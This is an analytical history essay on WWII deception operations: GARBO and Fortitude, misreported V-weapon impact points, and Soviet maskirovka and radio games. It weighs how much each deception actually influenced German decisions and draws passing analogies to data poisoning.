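To protect GARBO's reputation, MI5 let him warn the Germans of the Normandy landing a few hours before it happened. It had used the same trick in November 1942, when GARBO's letter about a convoy leaving for North Africa was postmarked well before the landings there but arrived after them. According to MI5, the Germans replied that his latest reports were "magnificent". On the eve of D-Day, GARBO told the Germans in Madrid to listen for an urgent message at three in the morning. They did not pass the message to Berlin until 6.08, after the naval bombardment had begun, so he could blame them for missing such a valuable report.

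On the night of 8 to 9 June, GARBO sent a much more important message that took 122 minutes to transmit. He said that he had called in and consulted his agents. He reported that strong forces were still waiting in the southeast and east of England, and that Allied aircraft were still bombing the Pas de Calais. He concluded that the Normandy landing was a diversion to draw off the German reserves, and that the next attack would probably come in the Pas de Calais. He added that a woman who worked in the Cabinet Office had let slip that there were 75 divisions in England.

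Madrid forwarded the report to Berlin. General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, had passed it to him by ten in the evening of 9 June. By 7.30 the next morning Hitler had cancelled orders for reinforcements to move to Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division on its way there. Tavares counts seven other divisions that the Germans held back to defend the Pas de Calais, though four armoured or motorised divisions reached Normandy.

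The timing fits the view that GARBO caused the order, but he was not the only source. Karl Heinz Kraemer, a German agent in Stockholm whom the British did not control, reached the same conclusion from Swedish contacts. Another German in Stockholm predicted landings in Norway and Denmark within days. BRUTUS had reported on 8 June that FUSAG would operate separately from the armies in Normandy. Hitler may have acted because several reports agreed, including some the British had not written.

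The Allies deciphered the German copy of GARBO's message, which proves only that someone forwarded his report. The halted division is better evidence that the German high command believed the story, although Google Arts & Culture, which displays the copy, describes the copy as the proof.

Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* raises a different objection, that the length of the message ought to have exposed GARBO, because a real spy who transmitted for two hours would have given the British ample time to find him. But the diaries of Guy Liddell of MI5, which Coldspur quotes, suggest that a real spy might have escaped detection. In a test that spring, GARBO's transmitter was on the air for a total of 29 hours over a month before Britain's radio security service sent out vehicles to look for it, and they began in the wrong place. The Germans did not know this, but they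 had taught GARBO to imitate British army call signs to avoid detection, and they may have supposed that the method was working.

### How many divisions the Germans counted

The Germans would expect a second landing only if they thought the Allies had enough troops left for one. Tavares gives two sets of figures for the divisions in Britain.

| Date | German estimate | True figure | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
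| January 1944 | 55 | 37 | 18 (49%) |
| May 1944 | 79 | 52 | 27 (52%) |
| Around D-Day | up to 90 | 44 | 46 (105%) |

The last row does not fit the others, since the true number of divisions falls just as the invasion begins. That number probably leaves out divisions that were in Britain but not available for the landings. The estimate of 90 also comes from David Irving, whom a British court found in 2000 to have deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. The figures for January and May, which Tavares took from Howard, are more reliable.

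The Germans were already overestimating the number of Allied divisions by about half in January, more than three months before Quicksilver II began. Of the 27 surplus divisions they counted in May, as many as 18 may have been in their files since the winter. The false radio traffic may have sustained the Germans' belief in those divisions and changed where they thought the divisions were, but it cannot have created that belief. GARBO's figure of 75 was also close to what the Germans already believed, which would have made it easy to accept.

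### Agents, radio or dummies

Roger Hesketh was the man best placed to compare the channels. He had been in charge of controlled leaks on Eisenhower's staff, which included feeding the story to the double agents. Between 1945 and 1948 he wrote a history of Fortitude, with an appendix that set the agents' reports on FUSAG beside the German intelligence reports that repeated them. The agents proved to be the most important channel. According to a British post-war analysis quoted by Tavares, the German high command formed its picture of the invasion armies "almost entirely" through GARBO, BRUTUS and their associates. Hesketh was astonished that the leaders of Germany had been "so fatally misled on such slender evidence".

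Other evidence supports Hesketh. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited GARBO's reports in his accounts of meetings with the high command. But Hesketh was judging a channel he had run himself, and his method probably favoured it. An agent's report has a date and its own wording, so a historian can recognise it in a German summary. A radio intercept may leave only a unit's name and a place. And since the agents' reports and the radio traffic carried the same story, a German entry that matches a report from BRUTUS could be based on both.

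The dummies contributed least to the deception. German reconnaissance aircraft seldom reached them, and according to Ricklefs the pilots who did recognised nearly all the fake airfields as fakes. The planners of Fortitude North had agreed in advance that elaborate dummies were not worth building.

Radio is the hardest channel to judge because it is unclear how much of the false traffic the Germans heard. Fortitude North was supposed to alarm the German army in Norway, but that army's radio reconnaissance units had gone to Finland to listen to the Russians. Coldspur goes further and says the Germans lacked both the organisation and the expertise to make sense of the false signals from Scotland. That is hard to reconcile with Praun, who says about 12,000 German army signal troops were intercepting enemy radio towards the end of the war.

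Praun also says that before the invasion his service had identified, in Britain, about 95 per cent of the units that later landed in Normandy. If so, it was hearing a great deal of traffic from England, and probably some of the false traffic too. But the figure does not show that its list was accurate, because it covers only units that landed and so leaves out the notional ones the Germans had wrongly included. It would be just as high whether they had listed no invented divisions or 27.

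Praun wrote of the months before the invasion that "no radio deceptions were recognized." He would have written the same whether the deception had worked perfectly or nobody had intercepted the signals. He also recalled that the radio picture hardly changed until the last day. The Allies intended this when they left operators behind to imitate departed divisions, but the picture would have looked the same if most of the divisions had stayed quiet.

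Another of Praun's recollections suggests that the radio deception failed. He says that after the landing, the head of his control centre in the west compared the units identified in Normandy with those previously identified in Britain. He concluded that most of the Allied force had crossed and that too little remained for a second invasion. An analyst who believed in the notional divisions could hardly have thought so. Perhaps the radio service had never registered them, or perhaps Praun, writing after it was clear that no second landing had taken place, remembered his men as more perceptive than they were. He does not date the conversation, and in the first days after the landing the conclusion would have been wrong even without the notional divisions, since about 44 of the 52 real divisions were still in Britain.

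The radio analysts did not decide whether to expect a second landing. Praun complained that Jodl and Hitler often distrusted radio intelligence, particularly when it was unfavourable. Jodl's staff kept expecting a second landing. Soon after D-Day the Germans captured a British landing craft near Boulogne, which seemed to support that view, though Praun thought the craft had obviously lost its way.

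### What the Germans would have believed anyway

Hitler may not have needed much persuading. On 27 May he told the Japanese ambassador that the main attack would come across the Straits of Dover after diversions elsewhere, according to WW2 Days' *Operation Fortitude Deception Ready for Live Testing*. This was almost exactly the Fortitude story, but the false traffic had been running for a month by then, so we cannot tell from the conversation whether the deception had worked or he had expected this all along. The evidence is clearer for Norway. Jodl said after the war that Hitler had always feared an attack there and kept about 150,000 more men in the country than he would otherwise have needed, so Fortitude North deserves little credit for that fear.

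The Germans were not certain that the Allies would land at the Pas de Calais. On 5 June an intelligence summary still gave the likely landing area as the whole coast from the Scheldt estuary, on the Dutch and Belgian border, to Normandy. The surprise on D-Day owed a good deal to bad weather, which had led the defenders to relax.

Some writers argue instead that Colonel Alexis von Roenne inflated the figures on purpose. He headed Foreign Armies West, the branch of German army intelligence that estimated Allied strength. In this account, he discovered early in 1944 that the SS intelligence service was halving his estimates before passing them up, so he doubled them. The SS then stopped halving them, and the doubled figures went through. Bowen, who retells the story in a review for the CIA of Anthony Cave Brown's book *Bodyguard of Lies*, adds the words "if true".

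The division figures give some reason to doubt the story. Doubling should have produced an estimate twice the true number, but the May estimate was only about 50 percent too high. The January estimate was too high by the same proportion, and the 11 imaginary divisions in southern England appeared even earlier, before the halving is supposed to have started. Only the least reliable of the three figures, 90 against 44, fits the story.

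Back to Normandy's *Alexis Baron Von Roenne* quotes a passage that gives an earlier date and a different motive. It claims that von Roenne hated the Nazis and exaggerated Allied strength from 1943 onwards to mislead Hitler. These dates fit better, but nobody could ask him about it after the war because the Nazis executed him in October 1944. The same page also says that the false threat to the Pas de Calais deceived him too.

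Deliberate inflation would explain only the total number of divisions. An officer who wanted a bigger number could have put the extra divisions anywhere in Britain, but a German map of 15 May shows them crowded into the southeast, where Fortitude had placed them. The Allies had also supplied their names, badges and commanders.

Preconceptions also explain the first week after D-Day better than the weeks that followed. A commander who had always expected an attack at Calais might well wait a few days to see whether Normandy was a feint. To go on waiting, he had to believe that there was still an army across the Channel. English Heritage says that the Germans believed in FUSAG as late as August. Bombing and sabotage caused some of the delay by slowing the German reinforcements that did set out. But the planners had asked for 14 days, and according to Ricklefs, Hitler kept the whole Fifteenth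 Army in the Pas de Calais until 28 July, 52 days after the landing, when he let part of it leave for Normandy. The next day the Germans awarded GARBO the Iron Cross.

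## False reports on where the V-weapons fell, 1944 to 1945

In mid-June 1944, while GARBO was still warning of a second landing near Calais, the Germans asked him to find out where their flying bombs were falling. They had just begun attacking London with the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying about 850 kilograms of explosive. Gyroscopes kept it on course, but its launch crews in northern France could not see where it landed and, according to telescoper.blog's *Doodlebug Summer* (2014), had no real idea whether the bombs were overshooting London or falling short.

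The British assumed that the Germans would correct their aim using the agents' reports, so false reports could make it worse. If the bombs seemed to be landing a mile too far on average, the crews would set the next ones to fly a mile less. This is the wartime case closest to data poisoning. Fortitude had required German commanders to believe a story about an army, whereas this deception required only that somebody trust a list of places and calculate their average, called the mean point of impact.

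### What the Germans could check

During the air raids of early 1944, before the V-weapons arrived, the agents had reported the location of damage fairly accurately, but in too little detail to reveal its pattern. In March they also began suggesting that incendiary bombs did more harm than high explosive, because the British had concluded the opposite.

The Germans could check the agents' reports on the V-1 against other sources. *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, describes how Colonel Wachtel's regiment, which launched the bombs, studied British newspapers. The regiment could use the obituaries of people the bombs had killed to work out fairly accurately where a bomb had fallen, until the British suppressed the notices. Masterman complained that London's evening papers also printed maps of the bombs in various boroughs.

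The British also worried about aerial photographs, though they had little reason to. *Double cross*, a 2019 statistical study of where the later V-2 rockets fell, draws on the memoirs of R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry. Jones wrote that no German aircraft photographed London between 10 January 1941 and 10 September 1944. He also wrote that a few V-1s carried radio transmitters, which let the Germans take bearings on them and estimate where they landed. MI5 did not know about the transmitters at the time.

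### Reporting only some of the bombs

Most of the bombs were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. They came from northern France, so those that fell short landed in the south or southeast of London, and those that flew too far landed in the north or west. Masterman pointed out that if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, it was useless to report that it had hit a cinema in Islington, because the truth would soon reach Germany. But no spy could be expected to see every bomb, so the agents would report plenty of explosions in the north and west and, where they could, say nothing about those in the south and east.

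In an invented example, ten bombs land at these distances from the target, in miles, with a minus sign for those that fall short: −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, +1 and +3. The true mean is −2.5. The agents report only the last four, whose mean is +0.75. The gunner thinks he is overshooting and shortens his range by three-quarters of a mile, which moves the whole pattern back.

| | True mean | Bombs the agents report | Reported mean | What the gunner does |
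|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten bombs | −2.5 | −1, 0, +1, +3 | +0.75 | Shortens by 0.75 |
| Next ten bombs | −3.25 | −1.75, −0.75, +0.25, +2.25 | 0 | Nothing |

Reports of all ten bombs would have led him to lengthen his range by 2.5 miles and hit the target on average. Instead his bombs fall 3.25 miles short, although every report he received was true.

In the second row, the same four bombs average exactly zero, so the gunner has no reason to shorten his range again. To make him shorten it further, the agents would also have to leave out the bomb at −1.75, which would raise the reported mean to about +0.6. The method is limited because each further omission leaves them fewer true explosions to report. The example assumes that the gunner has no other source and corrects his aim by the full average.

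### Allowing for OSTRO

The Germans also received reports on the bombs from OSTRO, their informant in Lisbon, who invented his agents. They believed him, and the British could not control what he sent. But the British could see his reports, so they plotted them on a map and worked out what their own agents had to say to put the average of all the reported locations where they wanted it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that OSTRO has sent 10 reports with a mean of −2 miles. The British can send 20 reports through their controlled agents and want the mean of all 30 to be +1 mile. The 30 distances must then add up to 30 × 1 = 30 miles. OSTRO's add up to 10 × (−2) = −20, so the controlled agents' must add up to 50, for a mean of 50 ÷ 20 = +2.5 miles.

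This works only if the Germans give every report the same weight. If they count each of OSTRO's reports twice, the combined mean falls to (−40 + 50) ÷ 40, or +0.25. A mean of +2.5 may also be hard to reach with true reports. Of the ten bombs in the earlier example, only one landed that far beyond the target, so several agents would have had to report the same explosion.

### The dispute over moving the bombs

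The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three armed services, approved the deception. They reasoned that any bomb the defences missed would fall somewhere, and that it should fall where fewer people lived. Some civilian departments objected, and the Cabinet rejected the plan because it thought that taking any direct responsibility for affecting where the bombs were aimed would be "a serious matter".

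Population figures give a rough idea of how many lives could be saved by diverting the bombs south. Evans and Delaney's 2018 geographical study, *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, gives the 1944 population density of London's inner boroughs as 10,373 people per square kilometre north of the Thames and 6,842 south of it. If deaths rise in proportion to density, bombs that would have killed 100 people in the northern boroughs would kill about 66 in the southern ones, saving 34 lives on balance. A minister could accept this arithmetic and still refuse to divert the bombs, because the 66 people killed would otherwise have lived and the government would have helped to put them in the way.

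Forces War Records, a popular history site, names Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, among the uneasy ministers. It quotes him, second-hand from *The 1940s House*, as asking, "Who are we to act as God?", and adds that he was overruled. Masterman's account shows, however, that the objectors won at first. The Chiefs of Staff then resubmitted the plan, and in mid-August the deceivers received a grudging directive to keep confirming the German belief that the weapons' range did not need lengthening and, within limits, to strengthen that belief.

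The directive told them to "continue", so the agents had evidently been sending misleading reports during the argument. But the directive came late. *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of Britain's official history of its home defence, says that Wachtel began to withdraw part of his regiment in about mid-August and fired his last bombs from France early on 1 September. In the third week of August the defences destroyed 74 per cent of the bombs they observed, so relatively few were left to divert.

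Forces War Records also blames the deception for the 141 V-1s that fell on Croydon, in south London, and killed more than 200 people. Croydon lay on the side of London from which the bombs came, so many would have fallen there anyway. The agents' messages might have shown how hard the British tried to redirect the bombs. *Did MI5 Make More Flying Bombs Land on Putney?*, a local news article, quotes the writer Ben Macintyre as saying that MI5 was careful to destroy those messages because it feared the reaction in south London.

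### True places and false times

The first V-2 rocket struck Chiswick, in west London, on 8 September 1944. Sixteen seconds later another landed near Epping, 16 miles away. The V-2 flew at up to 5,760 kilometres an hour, and the defences that had beaten the V-1 could not stop it. More than a thousand fell on Britain over the next six months. The Germans fired them from Holland, so a rocket that fell short landed to the east or northeast of its target.

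The Germans could calculate exactly when each V-2 rocket would land, so if an agent gave the time of an explosion, they could tell which rocket had caused it. The British doubted that the Germans could do this with the V-1. For the V-2, the agents therefore reported real explosions in central London but gave the times at which other rockets had landed five to eight miles short.

Suppose one rocket lands six miles short at ten o'clock and another hits central London at eleven. An agent reports the central London explosion but says it happened at ten. The Germans look up the rocket that was due at ten and conclude that its range setting was correct. If they use that setting again, the next rocket will also fall about six miles short. An aerial photograph would show the crater in central London but not the hour of impact. In machine-learning terms, the range setting is the example, the place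 of impact is its label, and the British have supplied the wrong label.

Jones claimed he thought of this trick on the first day of serious V-1 attacks, but Masterman wrote that times became important only with the V-2, a disagreement that *Double cross* points out. Masterman worked from the files, so he is the safer guide to what the agents sent, though Jones may still be right about when he had the idea.

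MI5 preferred to risk minor agents on this work, because the Germans might catch them lying. One was ROVER, a Polish sailor whom the Germans had spent a year training in Morse and radio construction. The Germans didn't answer his letters, so in September 1944 MI5 sent him back to the Polish navy. Soon afterwards the Germans began calling him by radio, and a British operator answered in his place, imitating his style. The operator fell ill in November and died, and his replacement learned to copy his imitation of ROVER. In January the replacement, posing as ROVER, told the Germans that a lorry had knocked him down in the blackout and dislocated his collarbone, which explained both the silence and any change in his touch on the Morse key.

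### Whether the V-1s changed course

The Germans believed some of the reports. The Allies captured a German map that placed the mean point of impact for one fortnight near Charing Cross, in central London, where the British wanted the Germans to think it was. Jones described a captured map, perhaps the same one, that showed both the agents' reports and the positions from the radio transmitters. The bombs were falling short according to the transmitters, but going too far according to the agents. The Germans explained the discrepancy by saying that the agents were particularly reliable, so something must be wrong with the radio bearings. The bearings were accurate, but the Germans trusted the agents more because of years of build-up material.

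Evans and Delaney mapped 2,420 V-1 impacts in the London region and concluded that deception had not significantly altered the pattern. For 2,111 bombs launched from France between 22 June and 31 August, the mean point of impact was in Dulwich, 5.6 kilometres south of Tower Bridge, the probable target. That error was less than 4 per cent of the distance flown and within the design limits of the guidance system, so it does not show that anyone changed the range.

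Evans and Delaney's mapping is strong evidence of where the bombs fell, but they did not test statistically whether the deception had moved them. They tested only whether the impacts were related to population and to distance from the target. They base their conclusion about deception on Cabinet papers, which they call ambiguous, and on German officers' statements that they had not changed their aiming points. For those statements they cite Michael Howard's official history and Hölsken's history of the V-weapons. But a crew can keep the same aiming point and still change the range setting to hit it. Evans and Delaney also found signs that the batteries used several aiming points in central London towards the end, which fits poorly with what the officers said.

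Jones remembered that the centre of the first day's bombs was near Dulwich. His memory may have been influenced by later calculations, but *The Flying Bomb* confirms that more than two-thirds of the 73 bombs that had reached Greater London by midnight on 16 June fell south of the river. The bombs were therefore falling short before any agent could have influenced the aim. Their average point of impact was in the same district over the rest of the summer, so the deception does not seem to have made them fall much shorter.

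The false reports could still have mattered by preventing a correction, because they gave the Germans a reason to ignore transmitter data that supported lengthening the range. If Wachtel's men would otherwise have added three or four miles, the reports kept many bombs out of the crowded districts north of the Thames. But if they would have fired at the same settings anyway, the reports made no difference, however firmly the Germans believed them, since falsified data can do harm only through a decision that depends on it.

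### Whether the V-2s fell further east

Masterman made a bolder claim about the rockets, writing that their true mean point of impact moved east by about two miles a week between 20 January and 17 February 1945 and ended well outside the London region. ROVER had come back on the air that January, and MI5 told Churchill that reports from its agents had caused a shift to the northeast.

*Double cross* tested this claim on 1,115 V-2 impacts. The study used a statistical model to group impacts that probably shared a target, so that rockets aimed at Norwich, for instance, would not distort the average for London. The model assigned 679 rockets to the London cluster, which had a standard deviation of about 10 kilometres in each direction. The researchers tracked the cluster's centre across overlapping 14-day periods and found no clear movement to the east. They concluded that the Germans had almost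 certainly been deceived, but that the rockets were too inaccurate for the deception to have a measurable effect.

The rockets' inaccuracy explains less than the study suggests, because averaging many rockets cancels much of the scatter. If the 679 rockets had arrived evenly over the campaign, about 24 would have landed each week. The standard error would then be 10 ÷ √24, or about 2 kilometres, for a weekly mean, and about 2.9 kilometres, or 1.8 miles, for the difference between two weekly means. Chance could easily produce a shift of two miles from one week to the next, but it would seldom produce a shift of six miles between the first week and the fourth, which is more than three standard errors. However, Masterman may have picked those four weeks because they showed the largest movement, which would make chance a better explanation than this calculation suggests.

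The study could also have missed the movement Masterman described. It calculated no centre for the London cluster when the nearest cluster's centre was more than 10 kilometres from Tower Bridge. The centre for the whole campaign was already almost 10 kilometres east-northeast of the bridge, so a further move east could have been left out of the results. The researchers also calculated an average position using only the rockets that landed inside London, which could not show a shift beyond the city. Their work casts serious doubt on Masterman's claim but does not refute it.

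Even if the average point of impact did move, the agents' reports may not have been the cause. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, wrote in his official despatch, printed in The Gazette, that the V-2 firing units had many misfires and used inconsistent methods. A change of unit or method could have shifted the average by itself. Walter Dornberger, who had led the rocket's development, wrote after the war that most intelligence arrived too late to correct the aim.

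Estimates of the lives saved depend on the same uncertain link. Masterman cited an expert who had calculated how many more people would have died if the mean point of impact had been five miles further west. The expert knew nothing about the agents and attributed the error to German miscalculation. He had calculated only the error's effect, but Masterman credited the double agents with a full share in saving "many thousands of lives". Andrew's later history of MI5 puts the number saved at 1,300, equal to nearly half of the 2,754 people the V-2s killed.

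TATE, who also sent false reports about the rockets, took part in a naval deception in 1945 that left clearer evidence of German action. German submarines could now recharge their batteries under water and lie in wait near the British coast, and the Royal Navy was short of mines. TATE reported minefields that did not exist, supposedly after hearing about them from a friend on a minelaying ship. To support the story, MI5 let him report the loss of submarines that had sunk for other reasons, before the Germans knew what had happened to them. Then a submarine crew signalled that a mine had damaged their vessel so badly that they had to scuttle it. They did not give their exact position, so the Germans assumed that they had struck one of TATE's mines and closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own submarines. Masterman could not say how many ships this saved, but he could point to the closure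 as a German response, whereas for the V-weapons he had to infer a change in the range settings from where the rockets fell.

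## Soviet false radio traffic and radio games, 1939 to 1945

In August 1939, Soviet and Japanese troops were fighting near the river Khalkhin Gol, on the border between Mongolia and Manchuria. The Soviet commander, Georgy Zhukov, was preparing to attack and wanted the Japanese to think he was digging in for the winter. His staff passed false information by radio and telephone, including requests for building materials on links they knew the Japanese monitored. Zhukov recalled in his memoirs that most of the false radio messages used a code that was easy to break. The staff also gave the soldiers a pamphlet on defensive fighting and broadcast the sound of pile-drivers.

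Zhukov's offensive surrounded and destroyed the Japanese force. *Soviet Operational Deception* (Armstrong, 1989) quotes the Japanese command in Manchuria as having "no prior clue from intelligence at any level" of an attack on that scale. This confirms the surprise, but Zhukov had also moved his troops at night and kept them back until shortly before the attack, so the false messages may have contributed only a little to it.

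The Red Army's word for deception was maskirovka. According to *Soviet Deception Operations in World War II* (Pirnie, 1985), the army's 1939 regulations took deception to mean concealment, simulation, misinformation and feints. A commander had to settle his maskirovka when he first decided on an operation, before his staff wrote the detailed plan.

Soviet doctrine divided deception into three levels. At the tactical level, units up to a division mainly hid themselves. At the operational level, an army or a front (the Soviet term for an army group) misled the enemy about a whole offensive. At the strategic level, the Supreme High Command and the General Staff planned deception for a campaign involving several fronts. The higher levels depended on the lowest, because campfires lit by a single battalion could reveal the presence of an army.

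### Learning the method again, 1941 to 1943

The Red Army had little chance to deceive anyone when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Stalin had purged many of the officers who had written its regulations. It resumed deception that winter. In the second half of January 1942, the Southern Front attacked south of Kharkov while its radio operators imitated five rifle divisions gathering elsewhere. In July, two fronts west of Moscow set up staff sections for deception, which used false coded messages, seven companies of soldiers and more than 800 mock-ups. The offensive they supported still made only slow progress.

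Operation Uranus, which encircled the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad in November 1942, relied more on radio silence than on false messages. The 5th Tank Army crossed the Don at night and was forbidden to use its radios. Engineers built 22 bridges across the river, five of them dummies to draw German fire. Soviet military newspapers ran articles about defence, which misled their own readers as well as any Germans who saw them. *A Little Masquerade* (Maier, 2016), a study of Russian deception, points out that maskirovka allows deceiving one's own side, whereas American doctrine directs deception only at enemy forces.

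German aircrews saw some of the new troops and began bombing the crossings on 10 November. Two days later Foreign Armies East, the branch of German army intelligence that studied the Soviet Union, predicted limited operations against the Romanian Third Army, which was in the 5th Tank Army's path. The branch identified the right place but greatly underestimated the attack.

Radio silence helps to hide an army that the enemy has not yet located, but if the enemy already knows where the army is, sudden silence can suggest that it has left. The 3rd Guards Tank Army had this problem in October 1943, after two failed attempts to break out of the Bukrin bridgehead, south of Kiev. On 24 October it received orders to move more than 300 tanks and self-propelled guns to another bridgehead at Lyutezh, north of the city, along a 200-kilometre route that crossed two rivers. The army left wrecked and dummy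 tanks in its old positions, and its old command posts kept sending routine messages. The Allies used the same radio trick the next year when divisions left for Normandy.

The evidence for this deception is unusually good because Armstrong checked it against German situation maps. On 30 October, when the Soviet tank army was already reaching its new assembly area, the German Eighth Army's map still showed it at Bukrin. For the following week, Eighth Army placed it just across the river from Bukrin. On 3 November, the map of the neighbouring Fourth Panzer Army, which was about to be attacked, showed it opposite Lyutezh. Armstrong calls the Soviet attack a complete surprise, but this last map suggests that Fourth Panzer Army had nearly found the tank army, though four days too late to do much about it.

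Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, who commanded the German army group at Kiev, did not mention the tank army's move in his memoirs. He wrote as if the Soviets had been strong everywhere along the river, which made the defeat look less like an intelligence failure. Other deceptions in these years failed because Soviet radio security was poor.

### Operation Bagration

By the spring of 1944 the Soviet General Staff could plan deception for the entire front line. Its main summer offensive, Bagration, would strike the German Army Group Centre in Belorussia. To draw attention away, the General Staff ordered one front, or army group, in the north to simulate a concentration of troops near Pskov, and another in the south to simulate eight or nine divisions near the Moldavian border. Real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols had to defend the dummy tanks, and the southern front had to photograph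 its own display from the air to check how it looked.

These photographs partly made up for a lack of feedback. Pirnie knew of no Soviet source comparable to the British decrypts. The Soviets judged their deceptions by their own reconnaissance, what prisoners told them and the outcome of the battle.

The 5th Guards Tank Army had to leave the south for Belorussia without the Germans noticing. The front it was leaving set up five false concentration areas for tanks and 12 for artillery, made tread marks and broadcast engine noise. Radio operators imitated the tank army's networks from a script its staff had left behind, and the script included some messages encoded badly on purpose.

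Midway's water report could be sent in plain English, but a military secret sent that way looks suspicious. A badly encoded message is more believable because the enemy has to work to read it and can blame the mistake on a tired clerk. Soviet operators had made enough genuine mistakes that a few more would seem normal. But the enemy may wonder why the careless messages all support the same story. Pirnie cites no German decrypt of any of these messages, so they may have had no effect.

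The simulation did not work completely, apparently because German agents reported that the equipment was fake. People on the ground can recognize dummies that look real from an aircraft. Britain could control what German agents reported from its own territory, but the Soviets were fighting across land the Germans had recently occupied, where some agents remained at large.

The order of events matters in judging what the deception achieved.

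| Date in 1944 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early May | Foreign Armies East expects attacks towards the Baltic or, more probably, the Balkans, and relative quiet opposite Army Group Centre |
| 3 May | The Soviet General Staff orders the simulations in the north and south |
| 12 May | The Germans add a secondary attack towards Lvov, in western Ukraine, to their forecast |
| 20 May | Hitler moves LVI Panzer Corps from Army Group Centre to the army group in northern Ukraine |
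| 29 May | The Soviet high command orders night marches and radio silence for the troops gathering in Belorussia |
| 2 June | Foreign Armies East dismisses the activity opposite Army Group Centre as apparently a deception |
| 5 to 15 June | Planned dates of the simulations |
| 20 June | The German high command still expects the main attack in the south |
| 22 to 24 June | The Soviet fronts begin their attacks on different days |
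| 28 June | The German high command recognises that the Soviets are aiming for Minsk |

The transfer of LVI Panzer Corps was the most damaging German mistake, because it deprived Army Group Centre of its only mobile reserve. But Hitler ordered it 16 days before the simulations were due to begin, so they cannot have caused it. He was acting on an existing German expectation of more attacks in Ukraine, which The National Interest's *How Russia's World War II Military Strategy of Deception Is Alive* attributes to earlier Soviet successes there. The threat in the region was also real, since the Soviets were gathering three tank armies opposite Lvov for a later offensive. At most, the June simulations could have helped keep German attention on the south for the last two weeks.

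The Soviets encircled and destroyed about 25 German divisions in Bagration. Maskirovka had led the Germans to undercount Soviet troops in Belorussia before the offensive, and Zimmer, in an article for Warfare History Network, puts the underestimate at 1.2 million men. That same month, Fortitude had led them to overcount Allied divisions in England.

A later operation suggests that earlier Soviet deceptions had depended heavily on what the Germans already believed. In December 1944, before an offensive from the Sandomierz bridgehead in Poland, the Soviets simulated forces elsewhere. They sent 15 officers to arrange billets for nonexistent units, so that German agents would hear of it. The deception only partly succeeded, because the Germans could see that the bridgehead was the best place to attack from.

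### True signals dismissed as deception

In late May and early June 1944, three of the armies in Army Group Centre reported Soviet preparations on their own fronts and correctly identified most of the places where the Soviets would attack. Foreign Armies East received these reports but found reasons to dismiss them.

Stalin twice dismissed accurate reports as deception, as Admiral Theobald did in Alaska. In June 1941 he took warnings of the German invasion for a Western trick to draw him into the war. The next spring he expected the Germans to attack Moscow again, so he took signs of their real offensive in Ukraine for a feint.

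Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the main attack will come in the centre, and then sees signs of a build-up there. Such signs would appear 60 per cent of the time before a real attack. If a feint would also produce them 60 per cent of the time, they carry no information and his estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If a feint would produce them only 15 per cent of the time, they are four times as likely before a real attack, and his estimate should rise to 50 per cent.

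The analyst therefore has to ask how easily the enemy could fake what he has seen. A few batteries and some new trenches are easy to set up. A large concentration of aircraft is much harder to spare for a feint, and the Germans had clear evidence of one in the central sector. They also supposed that the Soviet Union was running out of men, which made it harder to believe in two large build-ups at once. An analyst who tried to decide which build-up was genuine and which was a feint was asking the wrong question, because the preparations in the south were also partly real. The Soviets attacked in both sectors, starting with the centre.

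### Monastery and the two sources called MAX

A radio game usually begins when a security service captures an enemy agent and uses his transmitter. The best-known Soviet game, Operation Monastery, began with a volunteer. Alexander Demyanov came from a noble family and worked for the NKVD, the Soviet security service. He went over to the Germans in the winter of 1941–42, claiming to represent Throne, a secret monarchist organisation that the NKVD had invented. The Germans trained him, named him MAX and sent him back to report from Moscow. The Soviets captured the agents and couriers the Germans later sent to him. The NKVD turned some of them too, and by 1944 it controlled five German agent radio stations, according to *Misinforming the enemy (strategic disinformation) during the Great Patriotic War* (Danilenko, 2025).

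According to Danilenko, Demyanov's messages followed a formula in which about 80 per cent of the content was true and was either already known to the Germans or something they could check. The other 20 per cent was false and concerned matters such as reserves and planned offensives. Each message also contained one distinctive detail, such as the arrival of a particular train, that the Germans could confirm from another source. The true content resembles British build-up material, except that it was sent in the same messages as the false content.

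Danilenko's example, a message dated 15 October 1942, is less convincing. It contained the true report that the headquarters of the Southwestern Front had moved to Kamyshin and the false one that the reserves near Stalingrad were too weak for a counterattack. But the Soviets had dissolved the Southwestern Front in July and did not form a new one until later in October, so either the date or the wording must be wrong. Danilenko also says that the Germans taught Demyanov to use the M4 Enigma, their submarines' cipher machine. The article ends with an appeal to use the operation in educating young patriots. It does not show how anyone arrived at the figures of 80 and 20 per cent, so they are best taken as a later description of the method.

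The German side of the story is hard to follow because there was a second source called MAX. Richard Kauder, an Austrian Jew working for the Abwehr in Sofia under the name KLATT, supplied thousands of reports on the Soviet forces over a radio circuit also called Max. West (2016), in a review of Max Hastings's *The Secret War*, criticizes Hastings for treating the Kauder and Demyanov cases as one operation. Any German document that praises "Max" may therefore refer to Kauder's reports rather than Demyanov's.

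The British eventually decided that the Soviets controlled Kauder's network as well. They had warned Moscow about it, and West says that Moscow's failure to act in October 1943 seemed to confirm their view. But Moscow might have done nothing because it thought the reports were worthless. The encyclopedia article *Richard Kauder* cites a message of April 1944 in which the heads of Soviet security told Stalin about intercepted German traffic from Sofia. According to the article, their analysis found that the reports on the Red Army were mostly false. That finding would be odd if the Soviets were running the network, unless they had kept the operation secret from the analysts.

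### Whether Moscow gave away Operation Mars

On 25 November 1942, six days after Uranus began, Zhukov launched Operation Mars against the German-held salient around Rzhev, west of Moscow. It failed, and even the lower estimates put Soviet casualties above 200,000. Pavel Sudoplatov, who had supervised Monastery, claimed in his 1994 memoir *Special Tasks* that Moscow had used Demyanov to warn the Germans of the attack in order to draw their attention away from Stalingrad. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, dates the warning to 4 November. It says that nobody told Zhukov about the warning, and that it was the main reason for his heavy losses.

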